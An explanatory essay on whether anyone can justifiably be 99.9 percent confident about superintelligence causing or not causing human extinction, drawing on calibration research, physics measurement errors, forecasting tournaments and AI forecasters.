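# Can anyone be 99.9 percent confident in a long-run forecast about superintelligence?

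## What does 99.9 percent confidence mean, and who claims it about superintelligence?

Superintelligence usually means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Several large AI companies are openly trying to build one. People who study the prospect have disagreed for decades about whether humanity would survive it, and in recent years many have stated their views as percentages. Many published estimates of the risk fall between 1 and 50 percent, but a few people are close to certain that superintelligence would destroy humanity, and a few are close to certain that it would not.

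These estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and several better-known researchers then repeated their own estimates in public. Axios pointed out that inside an AI lab a figure of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while everyone else hears it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. Someone who gives a figure of 99.9 percent, by contrast, is claiming that almost no uncertainty is left.

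### Credence, odds and the price of another nine

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Two people can have different credences in the same event without either miscalculating, since they may know different things or weigh them differently. One old way to interpret a credence is as a bet. Someone with a credence of 0.9 should think it fair to risk $9 to win $1 by betting that the claim is true. At 0.999, the fair bet risks $999 to win $1.

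Those stakes are odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Near 0 or 100 percent, odds are much easier to think with than percentages. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent cuts the chance of being wrong to a tenth, just as going from 90 to 99 percent does, even though the percentage rises by only 0.9 points instead of 9.

By Bayes' rule, an observation that is ten times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false multiplies the odds on the claim by ten. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be ordinary or to have heads on both sides. A two-headed coin always lands heads and an ordinary one does so half the time, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. Ten heads in a row bring the odds to 1,024 to 1, a probability of just over 99.9 percent.

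| Credence | Odds | Chance of being wrong | Heads in a row to get there from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 1 in 100 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 14 |
| 99.999999% | 99,999,999 to 1 | 1 in 100 million | 27 |

Each added nine therefore requires evidence that favours the claim by about another factor of ten. In the coin example, that takes only three or four more throws, because the throws are independent and their effects multiply. Three arguments that rely on the same assumption don't multiply in this way, because they all fail if the assumption is wrong.

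Whether to trust a person's credences is a separate question. People usually judge this by calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days. If it rains on about 90 of them, her forecasts are well calibrated. If it rains on 70, she is overconfident. Of 1,000 claims made with 99.9 percent confidence, only about one should turn out false. If ten do, the forecaster has been right 99 percent of the time but wrong ten times as often as she said she would be.

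### What people mean by p(doom)

The nickname for this kind of estimate is p(doom). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He adds that people mean different things by "doom". Some mean that everyone dies, while others include the collapse of civilization, or a future in which people survive but have lost control over their society. People could lose that control without going extinct, so someone may sensibly give that outcome a much higher probability.

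The deadline matters just as much, since the chance that something happens by 2100 can't be lower than the chance that it happens by 2030. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens first, such as someone building superintelligence with present methods. An unconditional forecast also includes the chance of that first step. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with 95 percent probability, sees a 40 percent chance that governments will stop anyone from building it this century, and sees no other danger from AI. Her conditional figure is 95 percent and her unconditional one is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 percent. She could truthfully give either figure if asked for her p(doom).

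Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for some two decades, also objects to quoting a p(doom), or probability of doom. The post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his thread on the subject. He wants "action-conditional doom", a probability given a particular course of action, and he notes that people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of how things go. In his view the number mostly serves as a "weird astrological sign". The post recommends separating the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the chance of doom all things considered. One commenter objected that the first number could drastically overstate the danger, because the techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence. That seems right as far as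 it goes, and it is a reason for forecasters to say which of the two probabilities they are giving.

### Who has said what

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is the person most often named at the top of the scale. His best-known figure, "99.99 and many more nines percent", comes from a June 2024 conversation published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Fridman, not Yampolskiy, gave that figure, while introducing his guest. He later asked Yampolskiy for the probability that superintelligent AI will destroy all human civilization, and suggested a hundred years when Yampolskiy asked for a timeframe. Yampolskiy replied with an analogy, saying that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as perpetual motion.

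Journalists reported his estimate differently. Altchek's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance AI wipes us out* gave 99.9 percent within the next hundred years. A couple of months before the podcast, TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* had put him at 99.999999 percent, without a deadline, and Scribner's 2026 article gives 99.99 percent. These percentages look alike, but the odds implied by the highest are about 100,000 times those implied by the lowest, roughly the gap between a credence of 1 percent and one of 99.9 percent. It is hard to believe that anyone involved meant anything by a gap that large, and the figures are probably all ways of saying "practically certain".

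The outcome Yampolskiy is practically certain of also shifts a little. Fridman asked about the destruction of civilization. In his answers Yampolskiy talks about everyone dying, but also about people who are safe and alive but no longer decide anything, "like animals in a zoo". Much of his forecast is also conditional. He told Fridman that he sees no good long-term outcome if humans create general superintelligences, and in a 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post he said that if AI systems go on to superhuman level, "we are done". Altchek's 99.9 percent has no such condition, so taken literally it also implies that Yampolskiy is at least that sure someone will build superintelligence.

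Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wrote a 2025 book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title gives a condition but no probability or date. Lawfare observed that the two are confident in their thesis but spend little time on how quickly such systems may appear. Soares has given a figure elsewhere. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports that he told The Times the chance of human extinction is "at least 95%" if current trends continue. A 95 percent chance means odds of 19 to 1, far below the 999 to 1 of 99.9 percent confidence, although "at least" allows for a higher figure.

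*Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), a podcast interview published later that year, in September, covered the same ground. Soares called other people's figures of 25 or 30 percent too low. He also said "I'm not here saying we're going to die", because he thinks governments could agree to stop, as they once did with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. He was unsure about timing and said superintelligence could arrive within the year or take ten years, though probably not twenty. So he is very confident about what would happen if superintelligence were built, but unsure when, or whether, humanity will build it.

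Yudkowsky deliberately avoids committing to a number. In his thread he calls such figures "pretty rough log-odds" and says he does not force his mind to think in those terms. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which the step from 99 to 99.9 percent is about as large as the step from 90 to 99 percent. When a reader replied that one of his essays had encouraged the habit by discussing success in terms of remote log-odds, he answered that the essay "at no point tried to give an absolute number". Another commenter thought it was crazy to argue about AI takeover without ever giving a bottom line, and thought Yudkowsky was overconfident on the subject anyway. In these statements, neither he nor Soares claims 99.9 percent confidence.

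Yann LeCun, one of the three so-called godfathers of AI along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is at the other extreme. TechRadar reported in 2024, when he was still at Meta, that he put the chance of AI taking over or destroying humanity below 0.01 percent, less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out. That means he was more than 99.99 percent confident that it wouldn't happen, a higher level of confidence than the 99.9 percent Altchek reported for Yampolskiy. TechRadar gave no deadline. If both men meant the same event over the same century, one of them has given the actual outcome a chance of 1 in 1,000 or less.

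LeCun has since made a much weaker claim. In the newer statement, which Scribner quotes, he says that any guess is a wild one but that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who put nuclear holocaust at 10 percent could agree and still put AI doom at 1 percent, a hundred times LeCun's earlier ceiling.

Most of the statements that made news in September 2026 fall well between these two. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made the most exact one, giving an unconditional probability of extinction within ten years. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him as writing that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally thinks the chance is ">10% within the next decade". Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave at least 10 percent for human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's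 *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He had earlier declined to give an interviewer any figure because he was not particularly confident in his answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board that same week, gave no number. Axios quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (more reliable ways of giving an AI the goals its makers intend), he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss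 of control in the very near term. This second claim, about the world as it is, is much weaker than his confident prediction of what would happen if people built superintelligence without better alignment.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and left Google in 2023, has been giving numerical estimates for longer than most. TechRadar reported his estimate as 10 percent within twenty years, and the writer Andrew Doyle gives a later one of 10 to 20 percent within thirty. In August 2026 Hinton repeated the 10 to 20 percent on CNN, but said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In a BBC interview that Harford cites, he called 10 percent "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". A person who thinks the question is mostly guesswork can still have a best guess, but it ought not to be close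 to 0 or 100 percent, so Hinton's remark counts equally against 99.9 percent and 0.01 percent.

### Low forecasts are confident forecasts

Giving an event a 0.1 percent chance means being 99.9 percent confident that it will not happen, and both statements get the same score in a calibration test. Yet people seldom describe a very low probability as extreme, because it sounds cautious.

The best recent illustration comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) about AI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the death of more than 10 percent of the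 people alive at the start of a five-year period, or over 800 million people. Forecasters answered for a slow scenario, in which AI has become only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress: median expert's chance | Confidence that it will not happen | Rapid progress: median expert's chance | Confidence that it will not happen |
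|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 99.92% | 1% | 99% |
| 2050 | 1% | 99% | 5% | 95% |
| 2100 | 2% | 98% | 10% | 90% |

In the first row, the median expert gave odds of 1,249 to 1 against a catastrophe, and about half of the experts were surer still. Those odds are slightly longer than the odds behind Altchek's 99.9 percent for Yampolskiy, yet nobody would call the median expert a fanatic. The difference must lie in what is being forecast. The experts' deadline is less than five years off, the death toll has to be enormous, and the condition rules out the systems that people worry about most. These limits make high confidence easier to justify. When the deadline moves to 2100 and the condition changes to rapid progress, the median expert's confidence in safety drops to 90 percent, or 9 to 1.

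Anyone who rejects 99.9 percent confidence in doom only because nobody can be that sure about the future would also have to reject the 0.08 percent. Accepting one and rejecting the other requires a reason specific to the event being forecast. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets can be 99.9999 percent sure of losing because she can count the tickets, but neither Yampolskiy nor LeCun has a comparable count to rely on.

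Estimates in the same survey depended heavily on the size of the event. The panel also estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI causes a single event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the median member of the public 35 percent. The experts who give a mass catastrophe a 1 to 5 percent chance by 2050 thus think a serious AI disaster is more likely than not by the same date.

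Harford also reports on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. These systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050, close to the human experts' estimates.

### Ten percent a decade and 99.9 percent a century

Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" was for a decade, while the 99.9 percent that Altchek reported for Yampolskiy was for a century. In odds, 10 percent is 1 to 9 and 99.9 percent is 999 to 1, about 9,000 times as high, but the different periods may explain some of that gap.

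If we assume, for comparison, that the risk is the same in every decade humanity reaches, Hubinger's minimum of 10 percent per decade leaves about a 35 percent chance of surviving the century (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), and so a 65 percent chance of extinction. For the risk to reach Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent over the same ten decades, it would have to be almost exactly 50 percent per decade, since halving the chance of survival ten times leaves 1 in 1,024. Measured per decade, the two men's odds therefore differ by a factor of at most nine, rather than 9,000. Part of the remaining gap could be a difference of definition, because Hubinger meant the death of all humans, while Fridman's question was about the destruction of civilization, which some people might survive.

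Neither of them has endorsed the constant rate. Yampolskiy's description of the problem does suggest a recurring danger, since he told Fridman that the software would need to have zero bugs and go on having zero bugs "for a hundred years or more". Someone else might expect a single dangerous period, lasting perhaps a decade, after which the survivors are more or less safe. A 10 percent risk for the decade would then stay near 10 percent for the century, and most of the gap between the two figures would be a real disagreement about AI.

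## How often are people right when they are 99.9 percent sure?

Nobody can yet check Yampolskiy's or LeCun's near-certainty against the outcome, but researchers can count how often people are wrong when they are equally confident about questions with known answers. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein did this in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). When participants gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were wrong more than one time in ten.

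### A thousand to one in the laboratory

Plous, in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, describes the series of experiments. In the first, people answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave each answer a probability of being right, from 0.5 for a pure guess to 1.0 for certainty. The answers they called certain were right only 70 to 85 percent of the time. (Absinthe is a liqueur, but many people confuse it with amethyst.)

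A scale that ends at 1.0 is poorly suited to studying extreme confidence, because people who are 99 percent sure and people who are 99.9999 percent sure may both write 1.0. For the second experiment, the researchers switched to odds, which have no upper limit. They showed 66 people more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and asked them to choose which cause in each pair kills more people in the United States and to state the odds that they were right.

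The stated odds matched the results fairly well up to about 3 to 1. Beyond that, accuracy barely changed as the odds increased. Answers given at 100 to 1 were right 73 percent of the time, slightly less than the 75 percent that odds of 3 to 1 imply. Two later experiments repeated the test, one after a lesson on probability and the other with general-knowledge questions.

| Experiment | People | Answers right at stated odds of 1,000 to 1 | Odds that would have been accurate |
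|---|---|---|---|
| 2: causes of death | 66 | 81% | about 4 to 1 |
| 3: after a 20-minute lesson on probability | 40 | 84% | about 5 to 1 |
| 4: general knowledge | 42 | 88% | about 7 to 1 |

These error rates are 120 to 190 times as high as they would be if odds of 1,000 to 1 were accurate. When participants gave odds of a million to one, they were right 90 to 96 percent of the time, so the accurate odds would have been between 9 to 1 and 24 to 1.

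Listeners did have some reason to trust an answer more when it was given at very high odds. In the second experiment, answers at 100 to 1 were right 73 percent of the time, and answers at a million to one were right about 90 percent of the time. The actual odds of being right therefore rose from a little under 3 to 1 to about 9 to 1, roughly a threefold increase, while the stated odds rose 10,000-fold.

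Participants may not have understood odds, so in the third experiment the researchers explained how odds relate to probabilities, handed out a conversion chart and went over the subtle cases. This made little difference. People may also write down big numbers carelessly when nothing depends on them, so in the fourth experiment the researchers offered participants the chance to bet money on the accuracy of all the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or better. Of the 42 participants, 39 accepted. Together they would have lost more than $140, about $3.60 each.

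In a further experiment, the researchers actually played the game. Thirteen of 19 people agreed to play, and they were wrong on 12 percent of the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or better, when accurate odds would have meant 2 percent or less. Each would have lost between $1 and $11 if the researchers had not waived the debt. Since they agreed to play, they seem to have believed their odds, at least enough to risk a few dollars.

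People are also overconfident when they estimate quantities. In many studies, experimenters have asked people to estimate a quantity, such as the length of a river, by giving a range that has a 98 percent chance of containing the true value. Plous reports that across nearly 15,000 such judgments, the range contained the true value only 68 percent of the time.

### Were the experiments fair?

Psychologists chose the questions that participants answered, and that choice alone can make people look overconfident. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) warned about this, giving as an example of a "deceptive" item the question of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. People have good reason to associate potatoes with Ireland, and anyone who relies on that association will be confidently wrong.

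The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin developed this into a general objection. Suppose someone judges which of two cities is larger by picking the one she has heard more about, and this works for 90 percent of all pairs of cities. If she is 90 percent confident in her answers, her confidence matches her accuracy across all pairs. But an experimenter who chooses interesting questions will include too many pairs where the rule fails. She may answer only 75 percent of those questions correctly, and she will look overconfident.

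Some evidence supports the objection. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, cite studies in which overconfidence shrank as the questions came closer to what people deal with every day. But people can still be overconfident about familiar subjects. Plous cites experiments in which people made more than 10,000 predictions about their own and other people's behaviour, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points.

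At 99.9 percent, the choice of questions would have to explain a much larger gap between confidence and accuracy. If participants' odds of 999 to 1 were accurate for causes of death in general, but they got only 81 percent of those answers right, then misleading pairs must have been over 200 times as likely to be chosen for the experiment as the others, which is hard to believe of any reasonable way of choosing questions. However, the participants all worked from the same material, so a few misleading pairs could have produced many of the errors, and the 81 percent is less precise than the number of answers would suggest.

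A second objection concerns the hard-easy effect, the finding that overconfidence is worst on hard questions. According to Plous, overconfidence is greatest when people do little better than chance, and it shrinks as accuracy approaches 80 percent. Above that, people are often underconfident. Some of this pattern is arithmetic, because on a question with two possible answers, nobody can be less than 50 percent sure of the answer they prefer. When their accuracy is also near 50 percent, people who misjudge it will almost always overestimate it.

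The effect is a good reason not to treat 81 percent as a constant of human nature. People who give odds of 1,000 to 1 that Paris is in France will be right practically every time, and everyone holds thousands of beliefs like that. The experiments measured extreme confidence on questions that a fair number of people get wrong. Questions about superintelligence are surely of that kind, since some informed people are practically certain of doom and others of safety, and they can't all be right.

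Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's responses can make them look overconfident. Suppose someone's private judgments are perfectly calibrated, but she writes down the wrong figure one time in twenty. She is privately 90 percent sure of 1,000 answers and 99.9 percent sure of another 100. By mistake, she marks 50 of the first group as 99.9 percent and 5 of the second as 90 percent. She then has 145 answers marked 99.9 percent, and about five of them are wrong. That is an error rate of 3.5 percent, 35 times the 0.1 percent her stated confidence implies.

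Noise makes people look overconfident at the top of the scale because many moderate judgments can slip upwards and there is almost no room for slips in the other direction. It probably accounts for some of what Fischhoff and his colleagues saw. But Moore and colleagues note that by 1997 Budescu and Wallsten themselves were among those who thought overconfidence could not be explained away so easily. People who accept bets on their answers are also doing more than writing down the wrong number by mistake.

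*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes a test that doesn't require people to state their confidence as a probability. The experimenters penalized either guesses that were too high or guesses that were too low, and measured how far people shifted their estimates to avoid the penalty. Someone who knows she is unsure should shift her estimate a long way, but people shifted theirs less than their actual knowledge warranted.

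For someone deciding how much to trust a claim of 99.9 percent, the dispute about noise matters less than it may seem. The woman in the example has sound judgment but writes her answers down carelessly. A listener has only her statements to go on, and those she makes at 99.9 percent are still wrong 35 times as often as they should be.

### When scientists state their own errors

Physicists publish a margin of error with each measurement as part of their job, and later measurements show whether the margin was wide enough. In 1986 Max Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed past measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, explain the measure they used, the surprise index. It is the share of new results that differ from the old one by more than 2.3 times the standard deviation, or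 typical error, reported with the old result. If the error estimates were accurate, the index would be 2 percent. Hammitt and Shlyakhter put the actual figure between about 10 and 40 percent.

According to the blog Overcoming Bias, 7 percent of the largest set, 306 estimates of particle properties, fell outside the range that should have held 98 percent of them. In seven smaller sets, of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share outside the range was between 7 and 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent.

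Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity. If the stated uncertainties were accurate and errors followed the usual bell curve, only 0.27 percent of pairs would differ by more than three times their combined uncertainty. That corresponds to 99.7 percent confidence, which is close enough to 99.9 percent to make this a fair test.

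| Kind of measurement | Pairs more than 3 units apart (expected: 0.27%) | Pairs more than 5 units apart (expected: 0.00006%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% |
| Fundamental physical constants | 14% | 7.8% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Medicine | 7.4% | 2.0% |

For the fundamental constants, disagreements that should occur less than once in 300 comparisons occurred about 50 times as often as expected. Two measurements should differ by five units less than once in a million pairs, but in every field they did so at least once in fifty.

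Bailey's explanation is that a margin of error covers only the problems a scientist has thought of. At LEP, a large particle collider, physicists measured the mass of the Z boson for years before improved monitoring showed unexpected variations in the accelerator's magnetic field. They traced these to electric current that leaked from a nearby railway line and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe. Their earlier margins of error had not allowed for this current. Other outliers are plain mistakes. In one comparison of radioactivity in water, where the true value was about 31 units, a laboratory reported 139,352, give or take 0.82.

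Particle physicists have learned to discount extreme probabilities. After many false alarms, they adopted the rule that a discovery counts only at five standard deviations, a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a million tries. Bailey mentions two claims that reached six standard deviations and still didn't survive to publication, one that neutrinos travel faster than light and one that astronomers had found evidence of cosmic inflation. The calculated chance of a fluke was tiny in both cases, but the claims could also be wrong for other reasons.

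He also found that physics measurements made around the same time agree better than those made many years apart, which suggests that physicists of the same period share methods or expectations. Agreement among contemporaries is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the same is presumably true of agreement among forecasters.

Engineers have endorsed even more extreme figures. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth mission, NASA's official estimate was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. If that had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 launches would have been 1 in 4,000. A single notorious disaster doesn't test calibration, because people rarely write about the estimates that held up. Plous also asks whether NASA was really that confident or only needed to appear so. People could ask the same about any figure announced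 in public, including a p(doom).

### Weather forecasters and geopolitical forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. Plous compares calibration curves for forecasts of rain or snow and for physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia. The forecasters' stated probabilities almost exactly match how often it rained or snowed, while most of the physicians' diagnoses were overconfident. Meteorologists have also been working on this since at least 1906, when W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed giving each forecast a number to express its uncertainty.

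Forecasting world events is harder, because no two questions are alike. The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the early 2010s. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years of the tournament. The forecasts covered 344 questions, such as whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope, and most of the questions were settled within a year. IARPA picked uncertain questions and tried to leave out events with a chance below 10 or above 90 percent.

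Overall, the volunteers' confidence closely matched their accuracy. On average they were 65.4 percent sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time. But they claimed to be certain in 7.8 percent of all forecasts, about 38,000 of them, and only 84 percent of those came true. Forecasts made with certainty were therefore right less often than forecasts made at 95 percent, which came true 90 percent of the time. Moore and colleagues found that extreme forecasts were especially unreliable when people made them soon after a question opened.

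Some of the volunteers who entered 100 percent may have meant 99. The tournament used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so rounding 99 up to 100 barely worsens the average score. But rounding can't explain an error rate of 16 percent, because forecasts of 99 percent should be wrong only 1 percent of the time. A better defence is that IARPA chose questions with uncertain answers, so a volunteer who felt sure was often missing something. The 38,000 forecasts also concern at most 344 events, and one unexpected outcome could make hundreds of them wrong.

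In this tournament, volunteers in their third year were no better calibrated than newcomers, and people who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated on it. An hour of training did help. Among people who worked alone, it cut the average amount by which confidence exceeded accuracy from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points.

An older experiment suggests one reason expertise can fail to help. In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists and students a case history in four instalments and asked them the same questions about the patient after each. After the first instalment they were right 26 percent of the time and 33 percent confident, according to Plous. Their confidence rose as they read on, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. By the end more than 90 percent of them were overconfident. People who have spent decades thinking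 about AI risk, on either side, may likewise have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Prediction platforms and AI forecasters

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and see them scored. Its *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) sorted forecasts into groups by probability and plotted how often the events in each group happened. The plot covered only the first 48 questions to resolve, and its lowest group was 1 to 5 percent, so it can't show how accurate forecasts of 0.1 percent are.

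The site's record is much longer now, but it is usually summarized as an average. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives the community's average Brier score as 0.126 in March 2023, when always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. That is a respectable score, but it is almost no help in judging forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent. If two forecasters each make one forecast in twenty at 99.9 percent, and one is right 99.9 percent of the time at that level while the other is right only 95 percent of the time, the second makes 50 times as many errors there. Yet if they are equally good at everything else, their average scores differ by only about 0.002. Big misses are easy to spot individually, and in 2023 the community's worst, judged by its final forecast, was on whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX would default.

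AI systems have caught up with good human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news independently, another agent looks into their disagreements, and a statistical correction adjusts the final forecast. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a widely used test, but did slightly worse than market prices on a harder set of questions from prediction markets.

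AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, October 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals finished only 0.26 points per question ahead, a statistical tie, down from a gap of 20 points in spring 2025. These results are again averages, so a system could tie with the professionals overall and still be much better or worse than they are on forecasts above 99 percent.

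Alur and colleagues report that language models err in the other direction, towards underconfidence. They often give a forecast of 60 percent when the evidence warrants 85, and 95 percent when the outcome is already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected might happen. The correction moves these forecasts closer to 0 or 100 percent, by an amount that depends on past results.

Such a correction can improve the average score and still be wrong for forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. Suppose it squares the odds. A forecast of 60 percent becomes 69 percent, and one of 95 percent becomes about 99.7 percent. A forecast of 99 percent goes from odds of 99 to 1 to 9,801 to 1, which is nearly 99.99 percent. Most forecasts are well short of these extremes, so they largely determine how strong the correction is, and the same correction is then applied to the most extreme ones. When an AI forecaster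 reports 99.9 percent, somebody needs to check separately how often its forecasts at that level are right.

### What well-calibrated extreme confidence depends on

Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute weather forecasters' success to forecasting many similar events and learning the results quickly. A meteorologist who says 90 percent too readily finds out within a few months. Plous notes that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues were more cautious about the cause, and thought that training, special instructions or the particular quantities that meteorologists forecast might also play a part.

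Their caution looks justified, because feedback alone often fails. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier studies in which neither learning the outcomes nor being scored on them improved people's calibration. In the paper's own experiment, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was cancerous. They learned the right answer after each of the first 100 pictures. On those 100, they classified just under 70 percent of the cells correctly, yet almost half of their probabilities were either 10 percent or lower, or 90 percent or higher.

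The researchers fitted a curve to these answers, in which the real log-odds are a constant fraction of the stated log-odds, apart from a small shift. The fraction was about 0.28. At stated odds of 999 to 1 the curve gives real odds of about 7 to 1, which is what Fischhoff's participants managed on general knowledge half a century earlier. (The curve describes answers at every level, so its far end is only a rough guide.)

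Participants did improve after seeing the output of an image classifier that was right 94 percent of the time but gave its answers only moderate probabilities. When they later worked without the classifier, their fraction had risen to about 0.55, for which the same calculation gives real odds of about 44 to 1. Participants who saw a version of the same classifier with accurate, and therefore mostly very high, probabilities didn't improve. A hundred pictures are very few compared with years of daily weather forecasts, so the experiment doesn't rule out that feedback works slowly.

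How reliable people's stated confidence is also depends on whether the thing being judged stays the same from one case to the next. Bailey looked separately at six national laboratories with long experience of measuring standards of mass, length, electricity and the like. Their stated uncertainties for these standards were nearly as good as they should be, and a curve of the shape he found puts only about 1 percent of disagreements beyond three units. The same laboratories, with the same standards of care, also took part in chemical comparisons, such as measuring the mercury in salmon or the chromium in steel. There, large disagreements were about as common as among laboratories in general, probably because a kilogram behaves the same way every time it is weighed, whereas a piece of salmon can interfere with the measurement in ways nobody has met before.

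Physicians' calibration also varies by task. They were overconfident in their diagnoses of pneumonia, but Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite a 1993 study in which their estimates of patients' chances of survival were reasonably well calibrated, even though physicians don't normally put numbers on those chances. A good record on one kind of question therefore supports a person's confidence on that kind, but not necessarily on others.

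Nobody has seen a superintelligence built, so forecasters have no similar cases to learn from, and if the pessimists are right, nobody will be left to learn from the first. There is also little reason to expect AI systems to stay the same in the relevant ways as they become more capable. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure of either doom or safety therefore has to get that confidence from an argument, because they can't get it as a meteorologist does, by checking many forecasts against outcomes.

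## Can a 99.9 percent forecast be tested?

Even a forecaster who gets regular feedback needs a very long record to show that she is right 99.9 percent of the time. She can start building that record on ordinary questions but not on forecasts about superintelligence, so anyone who wants to test those forecasts has to look for a substitute.

### How many forecasts would it take?

A forecaster who has made many independent forecasts at 99.9 percent, all of them correct, may still have an error rate above 0.1 percent and have been lucky. If her error rate were exactly 0.1 percent, her chance of getting n forecasts right in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, and a higher error rate would make that chance lower. Statisticians usually reject an explanation if it would produce the observed result less than 5 percent of the time. Since 0.999ⁿ falls to 5 percent when n is about 2,995, she needs about that many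 forecasts without a miss before anyone can be 95 percent sure that her error rate is below 0.1 percent. If she misses once, she needs about 4,740. At ten suitable questions a year, the clean record would take her three centuries.

Good forecasters can easily fail this test. Someone whose error rate is exactly 0.1 percent has only a 5 percent chance of making 2,995 forecasts without a miss. Even someone who is wrong once in 10,000 forecasts on average would fail about a quarter of the time.

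A less demanding test compares the hypothesis that she is right 99.9 percent of the time with the hypothesis that she is right 99 percent of the time. Each success is about 1.009 times as likely under the first, so it raises the odds on the first by less than 1 percent. It takes about 331 successes in a row to favour the first by 20 to 1. A miss is ten times as likely under the second, so one miss cancels about 254 successes.

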